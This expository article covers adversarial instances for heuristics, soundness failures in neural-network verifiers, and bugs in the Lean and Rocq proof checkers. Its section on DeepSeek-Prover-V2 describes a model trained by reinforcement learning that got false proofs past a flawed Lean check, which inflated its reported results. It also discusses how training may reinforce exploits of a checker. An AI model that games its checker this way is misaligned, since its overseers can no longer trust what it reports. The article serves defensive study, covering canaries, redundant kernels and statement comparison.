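A slow instance does not prove how running time grows with instance size. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) established this for some heuristics by combining search with human proof. They used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program that generates an instance, and keeps the programs with the best scores. People then simplified the best programs and looked for a pattern they could extend to any size.

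One of their targets was best-fit, a rule for packing items into bins that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The items arrive in random order, and the score is the average number of bins used divided by the smallest possible number. The best previously known example scored 1.3. An ordinary local search reached 1.478, and FunSearch reached 1.497. FunSearch's solution contained many repeated sizes, which suggested a simple family of examples.

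Suppose the bins have capacity 42, and there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. The best packing fills one bin with the sevens and another with the sixes. Any bin that mixes the sizes leaves a gap, so the items then need a third bin. With more and smaller items, a random order almost always leads to a mixed bin. The score therefore approaches 3/2, which is now a proved lower bound for the worst case.

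Only one of the four problems that Nikoleit and colleagues studied concerned running time. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for the knapsack problem adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. It is slow if an intermediate list is much longer than the final one. The largest ratio of intermediate to final length that local search found was 1.93, while FunSearch reached 646.92, though the local search instance had 20 items and the published FunSearch program lists 27. Nikoleit and colleagues then constructed a family of instances on which this ratio grows faster than any power of the number of items. This settled an open question by proving that the algorithm's running time is not always polynomial in the combined length of its input and output.

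The method did not always work, and for a related clustering problem it could not even reproduce the known lower bound. When it works, the programs are useful because a person can read and generalize them, which is hard to do with a list of 3,000 optimized integers.

*MOSAIC* (2026) also uses a language model to evolve difficult instances, but looks for those that are hard for one heuristic and easy for another. If it finds only instances that favor the same heuristic, it treats that heuristic as the clear winner.

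### Searches over neural networks

No published search appears to vary trained networks to maximize a network verifier's running time. The closest experiment is in Scott's thesis, which describes Pierce, a tool whose learning agents control the depth, width and other dimensions of randomly generated networks with 100 to 400 units. In each of four experiments, Pierce searched for instances that slowed one verifier relative to three others, and kept 25 instances from 25 runs of 48 hours each.

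Each timeout at 300 seconds counted as 600. Over their 25 instances, the target verifiers scored between 10,058 and 10,899 seconds, while the other verifiers scored between 597 and 840. Each target must therefore have timed out at least nine times on networks that the other verifiers mostly handled quickly. But the networks were untrained, and there was no random control with the same budget. The objective also rejects instances that are slow for every verifier, so the results don't measure how common those are.

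Other networks that slow solvers down come from fixed rules or human designs. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition allowed three times as long for networks altered by Relusplitter as for the originals. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* explains that the usual alternative for creating new benchmarks is to retrain a network, which is resource-intensive and often leaves the true answer unknown.

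*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks whose robustness follows from their design. In one construction, the units come in pairs, and at least one unit in each pair is active for every allowed input. Many verifiers begin by treating units separately, so they must rule out the impossible case in which both units in a pair are off. Adding pairs makes the proof harder without affecting the network's robustness.

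Unlike the searches for slow SAT formulas, a search for trained networks that are slow to verify could use a gradient. For example, it could reverse the sign of Xiao and colleagues' stability term to reward unstable units. But the number of unstable units only roughly predicts running time, so the search would still have to time the verifier on the networks it produced.

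## When verifiers of neural networks give wrong verdicts

A verifier can use a correct mathematical method and still accept a false property. Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, which stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds every result to fit. This rounding can change the network's output, so a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network.

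### Rounding and the order of operations

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. From left to right, the first sum is 100,000,001, which the computer rounds to 100,000,000, so the final result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is 1. Exact arithmetic gives 1 in any order. If the next unit switches on only above 1/2, whether it switches on depends on the order of addition.

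Each unit in a large network may add thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the method used for convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across an image). Manino and colleagues point out that the standard file format for exchanging networks does not fix this order. One set of weights therefore corresponds to many slightly different programs.

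Rounding can break a property of even a single unit. Softsign, a function used in some networks, divides $x$ by $1+|x|$ and never decreases as $x$ grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the input 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger input 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999. So a proof that the mathematical function never decreases does not hold for the program that computes it.

Rounding seems to change few answers on ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated two benchmarks from the verification competition into C code and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 false properties. A counterexample still worked for 206 of the properties. The test didn't cover proofs, but it suggests that rounding matters mainly when a property is very close to failing.

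### Searching near the verified boundary

A search can target those close cases. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran such a search on two image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They trained both with the stability term of Xiao and colleagues to make them easy to verify, and did not design either to mislead a verifier. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimization solver.

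The search changed only the images. It dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error. Finally, it tried tiny random adjustments to the image to find one where a rounding error made the network misclassify it.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the convolution, for 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found an input that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had reported a proof that no such input existed. Of these 82 cases, 66 used CIFAR-10 images. The proof was wrong in 32 of the 64 cases for a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of the 64 cases for each of the other four implementations.

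These figures are weak evidence of how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images, because the search moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. But such borderline inputs exist for any continuous network that robustly gives one input a certain label and gives another input a different one. Somewhere between the two, the worst allowed change leaves the first label ahead by an arbitrarily small amount. More robust training moves these borderline inputs but doesn't remove them. MIPVerify also often became extremely slow close to the boundary.

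CROWN, a cruder and incomplete verifier that computes loose bounds, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were loose enough to leave a margin larger than the rounding errors.

### Designing a network around the arithmetic

CROWN's margin does not protect against an adversary who also chooses the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network with random weights and set one decisive unit exactly at its threshold. No allowed input switches the unit on in real arithmetic, so CROWN proved the network robust. But floating-point rounding can switch it on, and a random search found failing inputs for all five implementations. Later layers can enlarge the rounding difference until the scores look normal.

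In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes, by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's optimization solver. Verifiers that compute rigorous bounds without such a solver do not have this particular weakness.

A designer can get past those verifiers too, by exploiting the computing environment where the network runs. The output of part of the network can depend on the precision or order of its arithmetic, just as the sum of three numbers came out as 0 or 1. This part has no effect in exact arithmetic, so a proof that the network is safe is correct for exact arithmetic. But in one particular environment, the part makes the network swap its two classes. Tests on a different machine may miss this because the part is harmless in other environments. A verifier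 can't rule it out if its proof covers only the real-valued network.

People who knew how the verifier or the deployment worked built all these networks. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a decisive unit exactly to its threshold, and the gradient is computed as if the arithmetic were smooth, so it does little to steer training towards rounding errors.

### Counterexamples trained to escape attacks

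Wrong verdicts can also come from programming errors. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance in a set of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample to contradict it, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks with known but well-hidden counterexamples. Each network learned random labels for 20 random inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. For ten of the inputs, they chose a nearby point and trained the network to mislabel it. They planted nothing near the other ten, so that a verifier's developer could not assume every property was false.

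The training loss has two parts. One is adversarial training on all 20 inputs. The other applies to each planted point $x'$, with correct label $y$ and chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\max\{0,\; f_y(x') - f_t(x') + \lambda\}$$

Here $f_y$ and $f_t$ are the scores of the two labels and $\lambda$ is 0.01. This part drops to zero once the wrong label leads by $\lambda$, so it does not push the lead any higher. A larger lead tends to make the point easier for an attack to find. Training also reuses up to 300 recent attacks on each input, because learning to resist a new attack often undoes the resistance to older ones. When Zhou and colleagues used only the latest attack, as ordinary adversarial training does, they got no hidden counterexamples.

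Of 260 planted points in 26 networks, they kept the 206 that survived both AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from a correctly labelled point, although the perturbation limits were 0.5 and 0.2. These failures probably sit in regions so thin that the gradient outside them doesn't lead to them, unlike the broad failure regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which are easy to find by following the gradient.

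Zhou and colleagues then gave the 206 false properties to four verifiers, with 100 seconds for each. The table shows how many false proofs each verifier returned. Two of the verifiers ran twice, once splitting the problem on the network's units and once on its inputs.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 properties) | Tanh units (18) | Vision transformers (20) | Other networks (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
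| α,β-CROWN, split on units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, split on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, split on units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, split on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 0 |

Three of the four verifiers therefore returned false proofs in at least one version, and 39 of the 206 properties received at least one false proof. The errors in the first column came from a software library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the values inside. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers have fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their tool works with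 its external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. There is no evidence that rounding caused either error.

The shared library also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. According to Troxell and colleagues, the competition settles some disagreements by majority vote and assumes that a reported proof is correct when no tool finds a counterexample. Two tools with the same faulty component could pass both checks.

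SoundnessBench is the closest parallel so far to adversarial examples, because gradient training produced instances on which guided search always failed and some verifiers failed too. Guided search failed because training worked directly against such attacks, but training never ran a verifier. The pooling error that the hidden counterexamples exposed came from a layer setting that people had chosen, not from training, and it probably affects any network with that setting. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for at least 70% of the ordinary instances with average pooling, compared with at most 45% for the other convolutional ReLU networks.

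They still matter in practice, because many verifiers start with a quick attack and attempt a proof only if the attack finds nothing. When a property is false in an ordinary way, the attack often finds a counterexample, so the faulty proof code never runs. If the counterexample is hidden from the attack, the verifier goes on to attempt a proof, and the fault can then produce a wrong verdict.

On most of the other networks, the verifiers returned no false proofs but found few of the counterexamples. They usually ran out of time or gave no answer.

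A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still contain errors too small for the benchmark to reveal. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the bounds these verifiers compute. Across four networks, the first false proof appeared only after the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%. Rounding errors are normally far smaller.

### Networks that are robust by design

VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the opposite case. Its instances, which include the networks with paired units described earlier, are robust by design, so any reported counterexample is an error. The table shows how five verifiers did on 225 instances, with a limit of ten minutes per instance.

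| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | No answer | Unsupported or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight errors are false alarms, which waste a user's time but do not certify an unsafe network as safe. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the perturbation limit was 99.9% of the largest limit at which the network is robust.

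Some labels are more certain than others. For 31 instances, an optimization solver computed the largest safe limit, and such solvers typically use floating point themselves. For another 22, built from polynomials, the evidence of robustness is that a gradient-based search with 50 random starts found no point of the decision boundary within the limit, but SoundnessBench shows that even a much longer search can miss a failure. The remaining instances have a proof on paper.

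A separate test on networks that are not robust found a more serious error. A classifier with ten labels fails if any of the nine wrong labels can win, so a verifier must rule out all nine. A routine in one popular open-source verifier returned only the result of the last check, so the verifier reported a proof when the last label could not win, even if an earlier one could. Its developers have corrected the routine.

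Troxell and colleagues also examined what makes an instance slow to verify. On polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five test instances when the known boundary point was 0.005 beyond the perturbation limit, but only one of five when it was 0.0001 beyond. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300 made almost no difference. A large share of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when the network's output was sensitive to only a few inputs.

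The ranking of the verifiers depended on how the instances were designed. PyRAT proved all 14 instances with paired units, while NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2. On the instances near the largest safe limit, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31 and PyRAT proved 19.

### What the repairs cost

Developers can correct a faulty pooling rule or a bad loop once someone finds it. Rounding is harder to handle because it affects every operation. The easiest remedy is a safety margin, where a user verifies a limit of 0.1, for example, but relies only on 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because a designer can scale a network's scores until its rounding errors exceed any such margin. For networks from an honest source, the results with CROWN suggest that a larger margin would prevent most wrong verdicts caused by rounding.

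Outward rounding guarantees that the verifier's own arithmetic never excludes the exact value, because the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example with three numbers, the bounds on 100,000,001 become 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the bounds after the subtraction are 0 and 8. They contain the true answer, 1, but the verifier can no longer prove that the result is below 5.

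The bounds must also match the order in which the deployed network does its arithmetic. If the verifier subtracts the large numbers first, its lower and upper bounds are both exactly 1, but a network that adds from left to right returns 0. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. A faster convolution method or a chip with lower precision can invalidate the proof or require a new analysis.

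Another option is to remove rounding error from the network. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of suitable fixed steps, an implementation can round away its small errors and always reach the same result. Verification can then be both sound and complete. However, this works only for a restricted kind of network, and researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust. Exact fractions would avoid rounding in the solver, but they are probably too slow for large networks, and the results would apply only if the deployed network also used exact arithmetic.

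Software verifiers can instead check the C code that will run, with bit-level precision. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 properties of network code, allowing 15 minutes per property. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the properties and a wrong one for 3%. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. The ten false proofs all came from one tool, PeSCo, on networks that encode logic formulas.

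ESBMC solved 162 of the 912, more than any other tool that gave no wrong answers. It solved none of the formula networks with more than eight variables, although four ordinary network verifiers handled all the competition's formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Modelling every rounding step evidently makes the problem much harder.

ESBMC's record also shows that repairs do not always last. An error in one of its algorithms went unnoticed until an earlier version of the benchmark came out. Correcting it reduced ESBMC's wrong answers on the current benchmark from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 properties but got ten wrong. The 2026 version solved only 114, with no wrong answers.

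Another approach uses checkable certificates, in which the verifier writes out its proof and a separate, simpler program checks each step. An error in the verifier then does not matter if the checker is correct. Zhou and colleagues note that the existing method works only with a specific verifier, so it cannot check the answers of most others. Producing the proof also adds work for the verifier, and checking it takes time. A certificate does not show whether rounding changes the answer unless it describes the arithmetic used in deployment.

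## When learned search meets a proof checker

Proof assistants apply the idea of a checkable certificate to mathematics in general. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step. Here the artifact is the proof, and the property is that the proof establishes the stated theorem. The checker's verdict is therefore wrong if it accepts an invalid proof, even if the theorem is true.

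### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Formal proofs, like solutions to a 3-SAT formula, are much easier to check than to find, and Lean's design takes advantage of this.

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes a proof using commands called tactics. One tactic might simplify an equation, and another might search the library for a useful theorem.
2. Lean's front end runs the tactics and turns the result into a complete proof that spells out every inference.
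3. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks that each inference follows one of a fixed set of rules and that together they prove the stated theorem.

Tactics can be complicated and full of errors, because the kernel should reject any invalid inference they produce. Users have to trust the kernel but not whatever found the proof.

This largely answers the worry about worst-case hardness. An exact network verifier has to find the proof itself, whereas a proof checker leaves the search to the producer. Some true statements may have no short proof, so the search may still be hard, but the producer now has to do that work. The user can refuse any proof that takes too long to check.

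Some inputs are still slow to check, because the kernel also evaluates expressions. The number $2^{2^{40}}$ takes a few characters to write, but storing it would take about 137 gigabytes. Since August 2026, Lean's kernel has by default rejected any whole number that needs more than 128 megabytes. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the release notes from Lean's developer, says the limit protects the kernel from pathological or adversarial inputs.

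### Six million lines for Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the code that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. As ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports, researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote over six million lines of Lean to prove that the code meets these specifications. The whole process took four weeks.

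Reading the proof at one line every five seconds, day and night, would take almost a year. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read it all. Agents also audited the work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at.

The specifications need human review because Lean can't check whether they express what Signal's users want. The researchers tested their system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the code was insecure, which would have been impossible if the specifications had been too weak to cover the bugs. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were already known.

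Slides by Lean FRO (2026) describe Signal Shot, a separate public project to verify the same protocol and its Rust implementation. If the two projects write their specifications independently, comparing them could reveal requirements that one project missed.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

A check that takes little compute can still give a wrong verdict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train language models to write Lean proofs, rewarding each proof that passed the check. The first version of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn mostly from competition-style mathematics, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition.

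Within a day, readers noticed that two Putnam proofs printed in the appendix contained almost no mathematics. Both relied on a tactic that searches the library and suggests ways to continue. When this tactic finds no complete proof, it leaves a placeholder for the missing step, and Lean normally warns the user. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, the tactic could suppress this warning when the proof also contained a certain kind of expression. Lean then discarded the theorem without sending it to the kernel and reported no error.

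Lean users worked this out in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, begun by Jiang (2025). Huajian Xin, who answered questions there about DeepSeek's previous prover, said that its check had relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new prover's check probably did too. DeepSeek's check therefore never confirmed that the theorem had reached the kernel.

One of the false proofs is for a true theorem, that $n$ non-negative numbers with a product of 1 have a sum of at least $n$. The model tried to derive this from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but left the proof of that inequality to the search tactic. It also misstated the inequality. Thomas Zhu, a participant in the discussions, noticed that the exponent $1/m$ used whole-number division, which rounds it down to zero for every $m$ above 1. The inequality then becomes the false claim that the average of any two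 or more non-negative numbers is at least 1.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected results, one from miniF2F and two Putnam solutions by a smaller 7-billion-parameter model. Users found that the other 438 of the 439 miniF2F proofs DeepSeek had released passed a check of the axioms they depend on. The false miniF2F proof was in the validation set, so the 88.9% score on the test set did not change.

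The effect on the Putnam results is less certain, because DeepSeek had not yet published those proofs when the discussion took place. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a competing prover, later credited DeepSeek's larger model with 47 problems instead of 49. Two Putnam proofs are known to be false, but they came from the smaller model, so they may not explain the difference. Zhu strongly suspected that the smaller model's other proofs with the same unusual expression were false too. DeepSeek's paper had presented the model's use of this expression as a newly discovered skill.

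It is unclear whether the model learned to exploit the flaw or stumbled on it. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the smaller model used the expression "completely out of the blue". Xin had not seen the search tactic in any of the previous prover's proofs. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that a model can pick up such a trick by chance, without a plan to deceive. The model could have used the flaw to "prove" any theorem, yet few of the known proofs used it. One participant suggested that training had stopped before the model could start using it more often.

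This is the clearest known case in which rewarding a prover for proofs that a checker accepts led it to find a bug in the checker. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers had already fixed it in newer versions, but upgrading was inconvenient for DeepSeek. When one user tried the released miniF2F proofs on a newer version, 73 failed, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed.

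### Searching for proofs of False

Other people have deliberately used AI to look for faults in proof checkers. The usual target is a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Because every statement follows from False, a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement. In March 2026, Stérin, working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found seven proofs of False in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel.

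In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator compares the theorem that was proved with the one the user asked for.

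The next bug did affect comparator. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that was accepted by Lean's kernel and by an older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

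Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped an argument without checking its type. Nanoda did check that argument, but an older version failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. The false proof combined these two unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Lean's was reported, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

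In August, Lean's developers fixed three more flaws that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models and reported them. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes the finds to adversarial testing with AI and says that all three flaws require a deliberately constructed input. The table shows whether two other kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, shared these three flaws and the Collatz flaw.

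| Flaw in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Also in nanoda? | Also in lean4lean? |
|---|---|---|
| An argument in a nested data type went unchecked (Collatz) | No | Yes |
| The answer to an equality test could depend on earlier tests | No | Not reported |
| The kernel failed to reject a malformed term when testing for propositions | Yes | Probably not |
| A counter used to manage memory could overflow | No | Not reported |

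Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes for August, describes five definite soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five faults affected comparator. With the three from OpenAI, this makes eight fixed within about a month.

At least one of the faults was probably already present when Stérin searched. Lean FRO's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public test collection for Lean kernels, shows that version 4.28.0, five releases before 4.33.0, already had the fault in the equality test. The search may have been too weak to find it.

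Faults outside the kernel can mislead a user just as convincingly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual blue check marks beside a meaningless proof of the theorem. The flaw was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's rules. The security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

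In all these cases, people directed the search or built the false proof deliberately. The cases show how far a capable search can get against a proof checker, but not how often an AI system that is trying to prove a theorem ends up with a false proof.

### When a second checker helps

A user can run the same proof through several kernels and accept it only if they all agree. Suppose one kernel wrongly accepts a fraction $q_1$ of false proofs and another a fraction $q_2$. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a random false proof is

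$$q_1 q_2.$$

If each kernel makes one error in a million and the errors are independent, the chance that both err on the same proof is one in a trillion. But if the second kernel shares a tenth of the first one's faults, perhaps because its developers copied some of the code, the chance rises to at least one in ten million, which is 100,000 times as high. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its handling of data types is a port of the official kernel's code. Nanoda shared one of the flaws that OpenAI reported, even though it is written in another programming language. Running the official kernel a second time adds even less protection, because the affected versions rebuild the same faulty object.

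A search that can test each kernel separately does not have to wait for a coincidence. It can look for a fault in one, then for a fault in the other, and combine them in a single proof. The expected numbers of attempts are

$$\frac{1}{q_1 q_2}\quad\text{for blind trials against both,}\qquad \frac{1}{q_1}+\frac{1}{q_2}\quad\text{for separate searches.}$$

In the example, these are a trillion and two million. The difficulty now adds up instead of multiplying.

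Two faults can be combined only if each kernel also accepts the part of the proof that exploits the other's fault. The false Collatz proof met this condition because the official kernel never inspected the expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. It still needed two faults instead of one, and updating either kernel would have stopped it. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date too.

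During training, a second kernel helps most against faults the model finds by accident. If the model gets a reward only when both kernels accept a proof, trial and error has to produce a proof that exploits faults in both. A developer could also keep one kernel out of training and use it only to audit the results. Training would then reinforce only exploits of the first kernel, and the audit would catch any that don't also work on the second. Neither arrangement stops a model that can read the source code of both kernels and look for faults in each.

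### False statements as traps

Another defence is to include statements known to be false in the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous contributor to the Lean forum, calls these statements canaries in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025). A variant includes a statement and its negation and raises an alarm if the model "proves" both. This works even when the developer doesn't know which of the two is true.

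A canary exposes an exploit only if the model tries the exploit on it. Rute points out that a language model may not attempt to prove something blatantly false, so the false statements used as canaries need to look plausible. GasStationManager worries that if developers discard every model that a canary exposes and keep the others, they may be selecting models that exploit faults only where there is no canary. Nobody in the discussion knew how likely that was.

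GasStationManager also tried using language models as reviewers. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both identified the missing step in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof without running Lean. But both rejected a valid proof of another problem because they couldn't follow its compressed tactics. Such reviewers could flag suspicious proofs, but using their judgement as a reward would penalize correct proofs.

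### Checking what was proved

A kernel can check a proof correctly even when the user misunderstands what the theorem states. Rute's example redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication. Lean then correctly accepts "1 + 0 = 0", and its ordinary commands display the theorem in that form.

In May 2025, Rute proposed an official tool that would start from a trusted copy of the theorem. It would check that the submitted file contains a theorem with the same name and meaning, list every axiom the proof uses, and pass the proof to a kernel. The tool would have caught DeepSeek's false proofs because the theorem was missing from Lean's records. Replaying the file through the kernel would have missed them, since the kernel would never have received the theorem. Comparator now does what Rute proposed, but it still depends on its kernel, as the Collatz bug shows.

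Comparing against a trusted statement doesn't help if that statement is wrong. Rute notes that one proof in DeepSeek's paper concerns a miniF2F problem that someone had mistranslated into Lean. Other benchmark problems have contradictory assumptions, so anything can be proved from them. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 released proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina-Prover, treats these as separate failures. It inspects the axioms, looks for forbidden tactics, searches for counterexamples to the statement and scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

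Thorough checking also takes time. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that replaying everything a proof depends on suits important results but is too slow for a training loop. Rute suggested a fast check during training, with slower checks at intervals and for all published results. This is a reasonable compromise, though a model could learn to exploit a fault in the fast check before the next slower check exposes it.

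### Can a kernel be made robust?

Rute doubts that there will always be another bug. The code that users must trust can be small enough for experts to inspect all of it. Other kernels can check its results, and translations into other proof languages can test them further. Developers can also prove the kernel correct. Kumar helped write Candle, a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness. Lean4lean, a project led by Mario Carneiro, is meant to do the same for Lean, but parts of it are still unproven, including its treatment of nested data types, the source of the Collatz bug.

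Even a verified kernel depends on other software and hardware. The memory counter in the table is part of the system that runs Lean programs, not the rules of logic. Lean's developers also had to require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept incorrect results. A proof about the kernel's source code doesn't rule out such errors unless it also covers the software underneath, much as a proof about real-valued networks doesn't cover rounding.

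GasStationManager expects "a constant arms race". On this view, a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and training will then reinforce exploiting that flaw without anyone being notified. Many users also want to trust more than Lean's kernel. Eleven of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions use a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so Lean's compiler must also be correct. The one GasStationManager examined with o3 used the shortcut harmlessly, to count the elements of a small set.

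The record of 2026 gives both sides some support. Eight faults in about a month is a lot for a program whose purpose is to be trustworthy, and better models may find more. But a kernel is easier to repair than a neural network. KataGo, the Go program, kept losing to new variants of the same attack after each round of training. When a kernel's developers add a missing check, every proof that relied on its absence fails, including any written later. New code can introduce new faults, which favours a kernel that rarely changes.

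Specialists also disagree about whether a false proof that fools the software could fool people too. Some expect that within about a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result will withstand two days of expert scrutiny before someone finds the flaw. Others think experts would find it sooner, because they can export the proof as plain data and examine it with many different tools. For example, the false definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code, because the front end performs the check the kernel omitted.
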